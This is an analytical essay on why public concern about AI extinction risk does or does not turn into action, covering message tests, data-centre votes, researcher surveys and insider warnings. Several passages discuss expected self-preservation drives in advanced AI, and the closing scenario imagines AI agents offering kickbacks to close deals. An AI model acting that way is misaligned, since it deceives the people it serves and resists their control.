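People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. In 1977, T. B. Rogers and colleagues showed students 40 adjectives and asked one question about each, such as whether it rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word, or described them. In a surprise memory test, the students did best on the words they had compared with themselves. A 1997 review of 129 studies confirmed the effect.

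Trippenbach and colleagues infer that warnings about AI takeover fail because listeners cannot connect them to anything in their own lives. For example, nobody knows a person who was taken apart by "swarms of nanomachines". This explanation is plausible, but the fact that people remember deciding they were "shy" does not show that a personal connection would lead them to sign a petition. The personalised stories that Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested are more relevant evidence. They made distant risks feel nearer but did not reliably change what people wanted done.

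Some of Seismic's own results count against a narrow version of this idea. From its five-country survey, Seismic identified groups who were unusually worried about some aspect of AI and unusually likely to act. One group, which it calls World Guardians, votes and signs petitions at high rates. They are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, yet they feel their own jobs are fairly safe. They evidently don't need a personal stake to care. But Seismic chose the group partly for its habit of taking action, so we can't conclude that unselfish worry makes people active.

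Another barrier PauseAI mentions is that people who take the danger seriously may feel powerless, as if they had received a cancer diagnosis. This explanation doesn't assume any hidden mental defences. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, could easily picture the danger but felt unable to do anything about it. If he is typical, campaigners might achieve more by giving people something useful to do than by finding a less frightening subject.

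### A test of eighteen messages

Extinction may be a weak subject for a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025.

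If you ask people to rate messages from 1 to 5, many will give nearly all of them a 4. The researchers instead used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which forces people to choose. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions and so read 60 messages, counting repeats, seeing each message about 3.3 times and each theme about ten times. A message that people pick as most compelling and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

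Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording mattered least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups. According to the paper's abstract, it was the worst theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

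Some details of the ranking don't fit the three barriers well. Weapons of mass destruction are as much a reminder of death as extinction is, and people in focus groups kept raising the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Thoughts of death evidently don't put people off every message. People also respond to harms that don't affect them personally. The messages about jobs and children did especially well among people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired and have grown-up children, and people without children ranked the children theme second. The common factor may be that the harm is easy to imagine happening to someone.

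The ranking is less useful for deciding whether warnings about extinction work at all. Denise would have to choose a worst message every time even if all 18 would persuade her to sign a petition, and a best one even if none would. MaxDiff could produce the same scores in both cases. So the paper's conclusion that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action" goes further than the test allows, since the test found only that extinction was the least compelling of the six themes.

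Three messages are also very few for a subject as large as extinction, and a single message can change a theme's score. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme scored about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for a strategy based on everyday harms, so they were not neutral judges. A campaigner with more faith in warnings about extinction might have written stronger ones that scored better.

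More importantly, the respondents only said what would make them act. To measure action, researchers could show each person one randomly chosen message, offer a real petition, and count the signatures. The test also dates from October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026. A year later, about as many Americans told AP and NORC that government should keep AI under human control as said it should protect workers. People in that poll rated each goal separately instead of choosing between them, and losing control is not the same as extinction. But a new test might well find a smaller gap between the two subjects.

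### From jobs to extinction

If campaigners take the advice and talk about jobs, they may build a movement whose members want something different from what the campaigners want. Rules to protect workers from automation could be a good idea and still do nothing to stop a company from building a misaligned system.

Trippenbach and colleagues see this problem. They hope that different worries about AI will merge, as worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single concern for "the environment". Politicians who face complaints from many directions might then pass laws that cover more than the original complaints. For instance, after a series of suicides linked to chatbots, legislators might require companies to test their models before release, let independent auditors in, protect whistleblowers and pay for the damage they cause. All of these measures could also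 help with far more dangerous models.

It is reasonable to hope that worry about AI will lead to action, but Trippenbach and colleagues call this outcome "contingent" and don't present the environmental comparison as a prediction. Legislators might satisfy the public with age limits for chatbots and change nothing else.

Their example is also about children, while the subject that did best in their test was jobs. Testing products before sale is an obvious response to a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, because the chatbot is faulty. But no safety test would catch an AI system that replaces a receptionist, since it may be working as its makers intended. At the discussion Mills covered, the moderator asked Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, how policymakers should respond to workers' fears. Mamo suggested training and perhaps rules on layoffs caused by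 AI, neither of which would make an AI system safer. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said at the same event that he could understand starting with children, but wanted to "go big" with a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before companies release them.

Fear for jobs may not lead to political action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or to protect their own position. Jobs were the most effective topic in a test of which messages would make people act, but the focus groups suggest that many would respond by retraining rather than through politics.

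### What people did in 2026

Campaigners who warn about extinction have held street protests, including, according to PauseAI, outside Microsoft and OpenAI. Turnout can be small. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety in autumn 2026, the AP photographed what it called "a small group of people" outside with signs. One photograph doesn't show how many people protested that year, but opposition to data centres was clearly far larger.

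#### Data centres

AI companies need many data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) reports that few people had heard of data centres two years before the election. By August 2026, conservative farmers and ranchers had united with left-leaning environmental groups to oppose them, over shared worries about water, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI were building a $165 billion complex during a drought, a water lawyer from a family of pecan farmers was running for the county commission as a Republican.

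A data centre planned for Springdale, a small town in Pennsylvania, was to occupy a 47-acre site about 100 feet from a row of houses. "We don't want it," a lifelong resident told News From The States (*'We don't want it'*, 2026). POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28 per cent in January to half in October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions another poll, in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community.

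On 3 November 2026, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments. The side that wanted limits had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year.

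These results exaggerate how hostile the country is, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine of the 40 victories were on non-binding questions. Even so, organising a local ballot campaign takes far more effort than answering a poll, and these voters meet the definition of engagement as sustained attention followed by action.

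*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and the strain on local power grids. People might have the same complaints about an aluminium smelter, so it is hard to tell whether these voters were engaged with AI itself. None of the measures regulated how companies train or test AI systems, and a company that can't build in one town can try the next.

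Some observers think fear of AI lay behind the opposition. Mills reports that people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Explaining that the buildings also support Netflix and satellite navigation did little to change their minds. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but warned against dismissing their complaints about bills and water as irrational. Mamo heard less about particular dangers from AI than about a world "spinning faster" and slipping out of people's control. That worry is only loosely related to the belief that AI systems will seize power.

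To separate these motives, a pollster could randomly tell some people that a planned data centre is for AI and others that it is for storing bank records, then compare the share who object in each group. If the shares were the same, the opposition would have little to do with AI.

Ordinary voters can also do more about data centres than about extinction. A voter can't make an AI company test its next model, but if her town holds a referendum on data centres, she can vote for a ban that would probably send the building somewhere else. This would explain why people act on data centres, even if nobody is afraid of thinking about death.

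#### Votes for candidates

It is less certain that AI changed many votes for candidates. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and the CBS News (2026) exit poll found that opponents of a local data centre voted for Brown. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after taking a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that the issue helped shape key races, and that groups which spent heavily to support AI struggled to turn the money into victories.

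But Democrats did well across the country that year, and voters were unhappy about the economy. CBS News found that most people who opposed data centres voted Democratic, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue apparently wasn't important enough to change their vote. Denise could likewise have voted for a ban in her town and for the candidate she always supports.

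When Cygnal asked voters after the election which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So voters whose choice of candidate did not depend on AI still wanted the winners to do something about it. Legislators can safely support such a popular policy, but they risk less by ignoring it than if voters had made it a condition of their support.

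#### What legislators responded to

Politicians noticed the anger about data centres. POLITICO found that supporting data centre construction had gone from a slight advantage for a candidate in January to a disadvantage by October. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott still lost. Mamo took the governors' shift as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen either man's private polling.

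Less evidence connects public worry with the bills to restrict advanced AI itself. The alarm in Congress in September followed warnings from insiders and scientists. A few months earlier, hardly any senior congressional staff had expected AI to matter much to voters. Members may also have had the September polls in mind. But if a bill's sponsor mentioned that most Americans support it, that would be weak evidence that voters had prompted the bill, because politicians say this about almost any popular bill.

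It would be stronger evidence that worry turns into action if members of Congress who had opposed a bill changed sides after hearing from voters, or lost their seats because they hadn't. Some candidates may have lost votes in November over data centres. But 1 per cent of voters said AI drove their choice, so a member who ignored the danger of misaligned AI had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

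## What people who build or profit from AI believe, and whom the public trusts

Voters may leave AI off their list of priorities because they are busy with other things, but that doesn't explain why some people who have thought hard about AI are still calm. Herd suggests that most of these people work on AI or stand to gain from it, which biases them towards dismissing the danger. *Deadly by Default*, an introduction to existential risk for general readers, makes the stronger claim that AI developers have overwhelming incentives "to both say and actually believe that it's fine". It cites Upton Sinclair's line that a man will struggle to understand something if he is paid not to.

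### How a stake could lead to calm

AI companies could end up with mostly unworried staff even if salaries never changed anyone's mind. Suppose 100 engineers consider a job at an AI company, and half of them are worried about extinction. If 40 of the unworried engineers take the job but only 10 of the worried ones do, 80 per cent of the new staff are unworried. Their opinions are as well founded as they were before they took the job.

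Engineers may also become calmer about AI after they start working on it, because their income and their standing among colleagues depend on the work being worthwhile. That would be motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion you want to be true. Sinclair had this in mind, and it would be a reason to think the engineers have misjudged the danger.

Or the engineers may be worried and keep quiet. In 2024 journalists discovered that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Tarantola, a technology journalist, reported on a group that asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing such agreements. The group also wanted an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to directors and regulators, and protection from retaliation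 for anyone who went public if that failed.

Oil companies are a clearer example of insiders believing one thing and outsiders hearing another. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the global warming forecasts that Exxon's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that occurred, and found that most were accurate. For much of that time the company publicly cast doubt on climate science, though its own scientists had not convinced themselves that the science was wrong.

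### Experiments on people with a stake

Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers at OpenAI, but they have randomly given people a stake in other questions. In an experiment published in 1995, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident. One student played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for about $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each student guessed what a judge would award and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

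Among students who knew their side before reading the evidence, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more on average than those playing the driver. The gap was about $6,900 among students who learned their side only after reading. When pairs of students tried to agree on a settlement, 28 per cent of those who had known their sides from the start failed, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

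Selection can't explain this, because the students were assigned their roles at random. The timing suggests that a stake mostly affects how people take in evidence, and has less effect on conclusions they have already reached. An engineer who first reads the case for AI danger after joining an AI company, or someone who first studies it while working for a campaign group, is in the same position as the students who knew their side from the start.

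People can come to believe what they argue for even when they have no financial stake in it. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team a side. In 2022 they reported that debaters came to believe the position they had to defend, even on factual questions where they could earn money by answering accurately. Their beliefs shifted before the debate began, and hearing the other side didn't bring the two teams' views together.

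A third set of experiments complicates the explanation based on salaries. Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked more than 1,700 people to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, especially when they were hard to make out. But the bias disappeared when a pattern meant winning money. The researchers concluded in 2024 that people mislead themselves mainly to relieve anxiety.

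If that is right, an AI engineer's fear of having wasted ten years on something harmful may matter more than the hope of getting rich. But a catastrophe would kill Denise too, so she has a reason to avoid the evidence even though she owns no AI shares. Wishful thinking could therefore calm the public as well as the industry, whereas Herd expects the opposite from people with no stake.

These experiments show that a stake can bias people's judgement within an hour. They don't show how much it has biased AI researchers, who have larger stakes but also know far more about the question. We have to look at what researchers believe to assess that.

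### What surveys of researchers have found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents received different questions about extinction. The one that Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

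Someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at 5 per cent has not dismissed it. About two-thirds of all respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5 per cent or more.

The exact figures are shaky. Another group of respondents gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that humans' *inability to control* future AI would cause the same disaster. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the estimate should have been lower than the 5 per cent for all ways combined. The wording seems to have brought loss of control to mind, much as naming a danger does in polls of the public. The figures were also very similar to those from the previous survey, in 2022, although OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two.

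Critics also object to who asked the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

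O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own larger survey in the summer of 2024. They invited almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked, without offering a list of answers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse with 10 and misinformation with 9.

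Karanam sums up the result of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, for the same reason that Gallup's open question about national problems can't show that Americans are unconcerned about AI. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Both surveys of researchers can be right if many researchers take the danger seriously but few put it first.

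Researchers who can choose several risks don't agree on the most worrying one either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Only 27 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. The five-year limit will have discouraged anyone who expects the worst dangers later from picking them.

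All these answers predate the events of summer 2026, and researchers' opinions may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People can want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks, so the survey doesn't measure belief in extinction. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who work on AI are biased towards dismissing its dangers.

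#### Researchers compared with the public

AI researchers are much more positive about AI than the public is. In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through conferences. O’Donovan and colleagues compared their own respondents, who worked in 92 countries, with members of the British public whom the Office for National Statistics surveyed in 2023.

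| Survey | View | AI experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
| Pew | More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| Pew | AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9 | 28 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | under 1 | 36 |

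Most of the disagreement is about benefits, so this supports Herd less than it appears to. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about harms, researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 scientists who work on AI. Forty-one per cent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. If a stake in AI kept people from seeing its dangers, researchers should have seen fewer of them than the public did.

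People with a stake in AI could still overrate its benefits because of that stake, or they might see more benefits because they know the technology better. A comparison within Pew's expert group is more suggestive. Sixty per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Company employees have a reason to think well of their employers, but they also know more about what those companies do.

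### Unfamiliarity or self-interest

Field surveyed 111 experts, mainly to find out why they disagree about the danger. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, presumably because they think the risks deserve some work but less alarm than they get.

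The experts' answers tended to fall into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool believed that future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. They tended to want more powerful AI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The objectors on Hacker News who imagined robots that obey whoever made them would fit in the first group, so this disagreement isn't limited to people who profit from AI.

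Field thinks unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism, and writes in the summary that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The detailed results are less stark, because 21 per cent is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

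That connection is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation might also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Experts can also have the idea without knowing the term. Fifty-one per cent agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the short readings in the same study should have made more difference than they did.

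Self-interest does no better. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
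| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more dismissive than academics of the first three statements and slightly less dismissive of the last three, but fewer than twenty people from industry took part, so these gaps could easily be chance. Safety researchers, who earn a living from concern about AI, disagreed much more with everyone else. This is probably because worried people choose to work on safety, and because Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a single fellowship. But anyone who attributes industry engineers' calm to their salaries would have to explain safety researchers' alarm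 the same way.

On this evidence, unfamiliarity is a slightly better supported explanation than self-interest, mainly because Field measured it and nobody has properly measured self-interest. Beliefs about timing may matter more than either. Forty-two per cent of the experts thought AGI was too far away to worry about, as did Herd's friend from DeepMind, and that forecast could change as the technology develops.

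#### More worry in the companies than in the universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research and improve itself faster and faster. Everyone they spoke to at the leading companies took the idea seriously and discussed it regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics were more sceptical, and many had given it little thought. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if income made people dismiss the danger, since professors would then worry more than company researchers.

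The academics had incentives of their own. A PhD student said that raising such ideas at a university meant risking a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at an AI company said people in academia can't discuss them for fear of losing funding. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a meeting on the subject that October, traces the caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name because earlier researchers had promised too much. Professors who learned that lesson might dismiss talk of superintelligence whether or not they stand to profit from AI. Their caution may be a bias, but it comes from the field's history.

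Status can thus push people towards calm in one workplace and alarm in another. Field and colleagues' interviewees also pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" in powerful AI often leave universities to join the companies. Some sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they have to impress investors. The researchers interviewed only 25 people, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is.

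Belief doesn't always change how researchers live either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass us at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to carry on as before. Similarly, Denise is very concerned about AI but votes as she always has.

### Insiders who have given warnings

Some of the people with the most to gain from AI have publicly warned about it. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (Michigan Public, 2023), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

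In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to slow development down if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to use them yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

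On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports his claim that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives, if anything, use milder words with the press than they do in private.

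Several colleagues supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*), but also said that "the risk from present models is low" (Common Dreams). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

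These people show that someone with a stake in AI can still see the danger. They are poor evidence about the typical engineer, since Hubinger and Nanda work on safety, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried, attracts worried people. Most of them also continue to build AI, so their reasoning could be motivated in another way. An employee can accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still believe, because it suits them, that things will go better if their own company builds advanced AI first.

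### Whether warnings are good for business

Many critics argue the reverse of Herd's charge, that companies exaggerate the danger for profit. A product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, which investors may like. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, experts quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* doubted the companies' position, and China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump blamed "negative forces" for bringing the subject up.

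The companies might also want rules that hurt their rivals. Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit. That is 0.05 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company could sincerely support the law as a safety measure and also be pleased that it hurts the start-up.

Some facts count against the advertising charge. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, months before OpenAI was founded and years before it had anything to sell. Coxon left the company whose products the warning would supposedly advertise. If warnings were mainly marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reports the opposite, though we have only Coxon's word for it.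 The suspicion about rules is harder to dismiss, because a company can benefit from a regulation without having planned to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes companies that want outsiders to restrain all of them, which would protect each from being overtaken while it slowed down.

#### Advocates have stakes too

People who campaign about AI danger need donations, jobs and an audience. *Deadly by Default* discloses that its author works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose income depends on people taking existential risk seriously. Herd works on alignment. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, was one of the most generous funders of research on AI risk. The writer accepts that Bankman-Fried believed in the danger but suspects the belief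 also helped him feel he could both get rich and do good.

Selection also affects surveys of advocates. On an effective altruism forum, a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain beliefs, given them memos promoting those beliefs, then polled them and presented the result as what leaders in the field think. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk.

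Even surveys of outsiders can have interested sponsors. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a majority of the national security experts surveyed judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Former officials and retired officers are useful witnesses because most of them don't build AI. But the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey. When Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that companies should consider slowing down, the Future of Life Institute (2026) quickly pointed out that it had made the same point in its letter three years earlier.

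### When a motive matters

An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security (2023), encouraged readers to infer the motives behind different warnings about AI from the language people use. This can help readers decide whom to believe, but it is much less useful for deciding whether an argument is right.

What a person says is evidence only if they would have been less likely to say it if it were false. Suppose Denise thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an executive assures her that it is safe. She thinks the executive would say this 95 per cent of the time if the system were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. Her estimate should fall only to about 9 per cent, because the executive would probably have said the same thing either way.

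Then an engineer at the company warns her. She thinks an engineer would do so 30 per cent of the time if the system were dangerous and 5 per cent if it were safe. The warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise her estimate from 10 per cent to 40. But if warnings are also good advertising, engineers might give one 25 per cent of the time even when the system is safe, and her estimate should rise only to 12 per cent. The reverse charge matters because it weakens testimony in this way. A resignation like Coxon's is stronger evidence than a press release because the witness gives something up.

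An argument works differently, because a listener can check its steps. Carlsmith's six premises would be just as likely or unlikely if an oil company had written them. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. In The Deep Dish, a writer who has come to think that AI doom is silly admits to being embarrassed that so many fellow sceptics do this to people who worry about AI. Herd's charge is also Bulverism, directed at sceptics, unless there are separate reasons to think they are wrong.

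In practice, Denise can't find out how an unreleased model behaves in testing, so she has to rely on people who work for the company or have its permission to look. Someone with a stake in the matter can also leave out inconvenient facts without saying anything false. So a motive is a good reason to look for what is missing from an argument, though it can't show that the argument fails.

### Whom the public trusts

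Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026, 45 per cent said they had no trust in them at all, 29 per cent said not so much, 21 per cent said some and 3 per cent said a lot.

The public doesn't have much faith in politicians either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. In Pew's 2024 survey, 62 per cent of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. This may be why *independent* safety standards were so popular with Quinnipiac's respondents, though the pollsters didn't ask who should write them.

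In an earlier essay, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Herd argued that experts are the people who most need convincing, because the public reasonably takes its cues from experts it trusts. But many of the best-informed experts now work for companies whose leaders three-quarters of Americans distrust, and the argument from expert opinion did badly in AI Impacts' polls. People may still believe a source they distrust when that source argues against its own interest. In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read the views of either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing that they should have more.

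An AI executive who warns about AI has an advantage similar to that criminal's as long as listeners think the warning is bad for business, but loses it if they suspect the warning is an advertisement. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help much. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more if the guess was too high suggested about $20 on average, compared with $16.50 from advisers paid for accuracy. When the advisers had to disclose their conflict, they suggested $24, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

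#### Political spending

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence politics directly. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026 Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action (a different organisation from the polling firm Public First), which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Final spending for the year may have been quite different from these early commitments.

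The industry was therefore paying for both sides, although far more of its money went to the side that wanted fewer rules. Anthropic's donation is hard to reconcile with the view that profit always leads people to play down the danger. The imbalance in funding also makes it harder to argue that warnings are a plot to win favourable rules.

There is little sign that any of this changed what people think about AI. Chow found that the industry's groups had little success in November. Public concern had risen in the months before the vote, though it might have risen further without the groups. Political scientists would not expect a large effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. They found effects in primaries and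 ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

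## How incidents and daily experience of AI change attention

Campaign advertising seems to have little effect on what people think of AI, but Herd expects AI itself to change their minds a great deal. In the scenario Herd published in November 2025, companies deploy AI agents before they are reliable, and the agents make mistakes in public. A girl called Nora has an AI friend on her phone, and her mother complains about her own new AI "colleagues". Most people come to feel that they have met a new species, and they dislike and distrust it whether or not they have heard an argument about extinction.

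In Herd's account, companies keep giving agents harder jobs, because a system that does half the work can be worth having even if it makes mistakes. People see the agents making plans and decisions, so they think of them as beings rather than tools. Some of the agents' mistakes seem to show bad intentions, as when an agent offers a kickback to close a deal between two businesses. These stories spread quickly because people enjoy hating AI. People then connect incompetence with misalignment and start to worry about what a more capable agent would do. Herd thought attitudes might change as fast as attitudes to COVID did between February and March 2020.

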